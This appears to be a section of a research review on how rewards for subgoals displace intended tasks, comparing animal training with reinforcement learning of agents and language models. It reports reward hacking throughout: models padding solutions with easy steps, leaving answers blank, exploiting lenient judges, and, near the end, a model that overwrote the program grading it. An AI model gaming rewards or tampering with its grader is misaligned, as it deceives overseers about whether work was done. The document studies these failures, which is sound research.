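| Flipped brick | Height of the wrong point on the brick | Probably not | Unknown | A corrected grasping reward |
| Agents dropping and lifting a key | Satisfying "needs" | No | Unknown | Slower-growing needs |
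| Padded mathematics solutions | Each step's score | Yes | Unknown | Clip or Delta |
| Blank or one-step answers | Step scores | Yes, with some PRMs | Unknown | An outcome reward, in some runs |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Nothing, but they avoided a penalty | Yes, on hard tasks | Unknown | Counting them as failures |
| GPT-5.1's calculator searches | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT's goblins | A playful style | Yes, in most datasets | Possibly | Unknown |
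| OpenAI Five | About twenty events besides winning | No | – | No lasting displacement |
| Robot arm with the full staged reward | Each stage of stacking | No | – | No displacement |
| Mine-detection dogs | A share of correct alerts | No | – | No displacement |
| Kimi K2.5 | Creating subagents, finishing subtasks | Possibly, early on | Unknown | Kimi faded the rewards to zero |
| Milestones for one mathematics problem | Five steps towards the answer | No | – | No displacement |

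The cases differ mainly in whether the substitute behavior earned more reward than the intended task. When it did, and an ending was recorded, a change in the reward was usually what ended it. Animals that lost food by misbehaving stopped only when given a different object or a different cage. Most entries for persistence are "unknown" because few designers tested it.

### Steps the learner can repeat for pay

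Some subgoals that displaced the intended task could be repeated for more reward. Spock could keep delivering scraps, and the mathematics model could keep writing lines. But repeatability is not sufficient for displacement, since OpenAI Five could kill creeps for gold throughout a match and still went on to destroy the enemy's base. It is not necessary either, since leaving an answer blank and flipping a brick each happen only once.

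When step scores are averaged instead of added, an extra step doesn't automatically raise the reward, but a model can still raise the average by adding easy correct steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to a solution's average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to split simple operations into more and more steps. Suppose a solution has four correct steps that score 1 and a wrong step that scores 0, for an average of 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises the average to 0.95 and the total reward by 0.06 without correcting the mistake.

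### When a step can earn more than finishing

A designer can often work out in advance whether the rewards for a step could add up to more than the reward for the task. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that even people trained in reinforcement learning often get this wrong.

In one study, 30 students and researchers were asked to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step. The participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

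Of the 30 rewards participants submitted, 16 (53%) favoured the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for the reverse and −1 for being both. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.2 points per step. If the food is three steps away, commuting between the two earns about 0.4, so the reward works as intended. If the food is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before it arrives on about six trips in ten, and commuting earns roughly nothing. Staying at the water then earns more because success takes so much walking, even though the step reward is less than a third of the reward for success.

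Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and gave them matching numbers. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The people who trained virtual dogs made much the same mistake. All but one of the 30 added rewards for intermediate states, although the available algorithms could learn from a reward for success alone.

Booth and colleagues also found that participants had fitted their rewards to one learner. Among 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate test, the ranking of 5,196 rewards with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relation to their ranking with 0.8. With one reward, the agent was well fed for about 94,000 steps over 2,000 practice episodes at 0.8, and for about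 13,000 at 0.99. So a reward that causes no displacement in the agent its designer tested may cause it in an agent with a different algorithm or discount factor.

Designers rarely choose rewards by calculation. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars described how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward's ranking of different behaviours agrees with a person's. This score could reveal the problem with the drinking agent's reward, but only if someone thinks to include endless drinking among the behaviours compared.

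A subgoal can displace the intended task even without a large reward, as the flipped brick and Metoyer's key-dropping agents show. A learner that hasn't mastered the task may settle for the subgoal's smaller reward.

### More capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better learners exploit a flawed reward more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes and separately measured performance on the true objective.

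For five of the nine rewards, performance on the true objective fell as networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly. One traffic simulation rewarded high average speed, although the true objective was short journeys. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway traffic kept its speed but the stopped car never completed its journey.

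A designer could easily have missed this, because in most cases the flawed reward and the true objective still rose and fell together across episodes, even for the networks that exploited the flaw.

These rewards were flawed versions of a whole objective rather than rewards for individual steps, so they are only indirect evidence about displacement. They do suggest that a better learner is more likely to find whichever behavior earns more reward. Greater ability would then make displacement more likely when the substitute earns more than the intended task, and less likely when the task earns more. For example, the robot arm that couldn't yet stack bricks would have stopped flipping them if it had been a better learner.

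### Steps that leave the task where it was

Whether a rewarded subgoal helps with the intended task looks like one of the better predictors of displacement. Destroying towers and earning gold in Dota 2 both help a team win, but the headings in the padded solutions did not help solve the problems, and trivial subtasks for idle subagents would not help either. One group has tested something close to this predictor.

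Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals, using a judge that rewarded every correct answer and any answer that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty judges, gives the results for two of the chosen words. The model reached 85.6% accuracy with an accurate judge, but levelled off at 64.3% when "Certainly" earned reward and fell to 0.6% when "python" did.

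The model that learned to write "Certainly" still worked through the sum. Once nearly all its answers began that way, nearly all of them earned the reward, so the reward provided little further training signal. The model that learned to write "python" wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the answers that contain phrase $t$ before training, and let $A^*(y)$ be how far answer $y$ beats the average for its question under an accurate judge. Then

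$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A positive $C(t)$ means that the phrase tends to accompany correct answers. They repeated the training with a range of three-word phrases and found this pattern:

| Before training, the phrase was | Mostly in correct answers | Mostly in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| More common | Accuracy levelled off too low | Accuracy collapsed |
| Less common | The phrase spread, and accuracy levelled off too low | The phrase faded and did no harm |

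The bottom right cell matters most for prediction. A harmful step that the learner seldom performs may disappear before the reward can reinforce it. But the phrases the researchers selected all appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so even the "less common" ones appeared in about one answer in twenty. The task was also simple arithmetic, with a fault that they had planted.

### Judges that make mistakes

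Judging errors contributed to displacement in the cases of the flipped brick, the padded solutions and the blank answers. The boat and Spock were judged accurately, since the boat did hit each target and each of Spock's scraps was litter. Displacement therefore doesn't require judging errors, and often has other causes.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a judge's errors matters more than their number. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. These errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. In another study, the judge was a language model that tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning. By the end of training against this judge, 94% of the outputs read "Thought Process:".

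A judge that makes fewer mistakes can do more damage if those mistakes are all in the same direction. Egashira and colleagues compared a judge that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one with a judge that accepted them on only one side. The second judge accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low, and the results were worse.

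Wrongly rewarding a failure usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting a success. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports this for agents that got extra rewards from a model judging images. But some wrong rewards are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines existing gaps in a real set of programming tests rather than planted errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, such gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems about the same. The gaps were specific to particular tasks, so the model could not learn a general trick from them.

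### Habits the learner already has

Instinct explains the cases in which animals lost food by performing the substitute behavior. Language models have no instincts, but they learn habits from text before reinforcement learning, and rewards can bring out those habits.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics questions with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding particular wrong answers by 24.1.

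Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it could not run code and made up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Llama and OLMo models, which had no comparably useful habit, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

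Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that contained "python". Within 20 updates the model was writing code in more than 99% of its answers, and its accuracy improved. Rewarding the same word ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that the effect of rewarding a step depends on what the learner already does along with it.

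Researchers still dispute why random rewards would strengthen any habit. One explanation is clipping, which limits how far a training update can change the probability of each word. If a probability can rise by at most 20% of its current value, a word at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while a word at 90% can reach 100% without hitting the limit. Common habits could then grow at the expense of rare ones even when the rewards carry no information. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the runs no longer improved reliably. Their June 2025 paper offered clipping as a hypothesis, and the February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation.

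*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees, arguing that under random rewards clipping mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the wording of 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes another test, using newly generated arithmetic problems, in which only correct rewards gave lasting gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the switch from reasoning to recall to particular layers of the network.

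Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open. There is strong evidence that contamination explains the size of the gains, since random and other uninformative rewards helped far less on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training. But contamination doesn't explain why the share of answers with code rose. Both sides accept that the rewards drew out something the model already had.

This resembles the Brelands' chickens, which scratched at a platform when they only had to stand on it. The resemblance is weaker when the habit reduces reward. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but only 39.9% of those answers were right, compared with 61.5% of its answers without code. Rewarding correct answers made the model write code less often. Across the rewards that shifted this habit, the switch from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of the model's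 improvement. The Brelands' pigs would also have earned more by dropping their habit, but it grew stronger. Reward could change Qwen's initial habit, whereas the pull towards food signals in Dayan and colleagues' model is permanent.

Developers sometimes build in a permanent pull of their own. Many add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. Under that penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

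$$\pi_{\text{original}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward. Suppose the original model follows a habit 99% of the time, and the alternative earns 0.1 points more. With $\beta = 0.01$, the alternative ends up above 99%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only from 1% to about 2.7%, so the habit survives although it loses reward. This is close to unpaid displacement, and no amount of further training would remove it.

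### Step rewards that never stop

Many subgoal rewards in AI systems last for the whole of training, but that alone doesn't predict failure. OpenAI Five and the brick-stacking arm kept their subgoal rewards to the end and did well. The raccoon's trainers stopped feeding him for just picking up a coin, and the act still failed.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, changed this one condition. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of film-trailer editing task. In the longest, Fine Cut, the model adds sound and transitions to a rough edit. One language model scored each turn, and a different one helped score the finished work. The process reward, which is the reward for individual turns, kept the same weight for all 50 updates in one version, while in another its weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

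At first the process reward improved the model's tool use and got it to look at the footage more. When the reward was kept in place, the turn scores kept rising but the model finished fewer tasks. It reasoned at excessive length and repeated unnecessary tool calls. On every kind of task except Fine Cut, it scored below a model trained on the outcome reward alone.

Withdrawing the process reward gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for the outcome reward alone. Most of this advantage came from Fine Cut, where the score was 0.293 when the process reward was withdrawn, 0.239 when it was kept, and 0.201 with the outcome reward alone.

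This is the most direct evidence that permanence matters. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained model four times, which reduces noise in the scores but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The test also included only 26 Fine Cut tasks. The timing may have mattered, since a later withdrawal would have given the needless tool calls more time to become established.

### What keeps a behaviour going after the pay stops

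Withdrawing a reward helps only if the behaviour then fades. Research on animals offers two findings about when it does.

John Nevin and Randolph Grace reviewed the first in *Behavioral Momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000). Suppose a pigeon gets food more often for pecking when a key is red than when it is green. If the experimenter disrupts both, for example by feeding the bird beforehand, pecking falls by a smaller proportion on red. In its simplest form, the theory is

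$$\log\frac{B_x}{B_0} = -\frac{x}{r^{\,b}}$$

Here $B_0$ is the rate of pecking before the disruption, $B_x$ the rate during it, $x$ the strength of the disruption, and $r$ the rate of food delivery while that colour is present. The exponent $b$ is often about 0.5. With that value, a disruption that cuts pecking to 25% of its old rate would cut it only to 50% if the bird had been getting food four times as often.

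Adding food that the pigeon hasn't worked for has the same effect. The pigeon pecks more slowly but more persistently. So persistence seems to depend on how much food the animal has received while a signal was present, not only on how much its responses have earned. This may help to explain why the pigs persisted with coins that always came before food. The main complication is that when food stops, animals that were fed for every response often give up sooner than animals fed for only some, probably because they notice the change more easily.

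More free reward makes the pigeon give up later, but it would make a simple Q-learning program give up sooner. Suppose the program always takes the action with the higher estimated value, counts only the next reward and has a learning rate of 0.1. It earns 1 point for pecking, plus a free 0.1 points whatever it does. When all rewards stop, it pecks 23 more times before it first does nothing. If the free reward is 1 point instead, it pecks only 7 more times, because its estimate for doing nothing is higher.

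Gupta and Joshi note that when a language model is trained with GRPO, a group of answers with identical rewards gives no learning signal, so withdrawing a reward from every answer does not weaken the habit it reinforced. The habit weakens only if the group includes a different answer that earns more reward. If a model follows a habit 90% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of including an alternative. At 99.9%, the chance falls to 0.8%. Well-established habits therefore fade slowly, for a reason unrelated to the rate of food in the pigeon experiments.

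The second finding is resurgence, the return of an earlier behaviour when a later one is no longer rewarded. Robert Epstein (1983) fed pigeons for pecking a key, stopped, then fed them for another movement. When he stopped rewarding that movement too, the birds went back to pecking the key.

Resurgence could have contributed to the raccoon's trouble. When his trainers began to require two coins, dropping the first no longer brought food, which might have revived the handling that had once been rewarded. But he was already rubbing the coin when only one was required, so resurgence can't be the whole explanation.

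The same Q-learning program should show resurgence. Suppose action A earns 1 point until its reward stops, while action B earns 0.5. After seven unrewarded attempts, the estimate for A falls to 0.48, and the program switches to B and stops updating A. If B then stops being rewarded, one attempt lowers its estimate to 0.45, below A's 0.48, and the program returns to A. A designer who replaces one reward with another could in principle bring back the first behaviour by withdrawing the second reward.

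Two experiments on language models are relevant to these questions, but neither directly tests either effect. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty judge with an accurate one at regular intervals. Using the accurate judge on every tenth update largely restored accuracy where it had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second update. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty judge was still rewarding the phrase in between, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that reward stopped.

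Gupta and Joshi describe another study, in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. The model tried this, failed, and stopped trying. It later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward. This resembles resurgence, except that the early attempts had never been rewarded.

### Gaps in the evidence

People noticed most of these cases because something went wrong. They rarely write papers about subgoal rewards that worked as intended, so the number of cases in the table doesn't measure how often displacement happens. The conditions also tend to occur together. The padded solutions involved a repeatable step, a high total reward, useless work, a mistaken judge and a permanent reward, and we can't tell from that case alone which of these were necessary.

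Few studies change one condition at a time. Zhao and colleagues varied only withdrawal, and Egashira and colleagues varied only the pattern of errors, but each used small models and one family of tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. The experiments with random rewards suggest that Qwen's habits are unusual, so results about existing habits may not carry over to other models.

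Two studies come closest to using unselected samples. Booth and colleagues found that 16 of 30 rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, and Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that five of nine did harm. Neither result shows how often rewards fail in ordinary practice, because Booth and colleagues counted a reward as faulty if its best policy was wrong in any layout, whether or not an agent would have learned that policy, and Pan and colleagues designed all nine of their rewards to be flawed.
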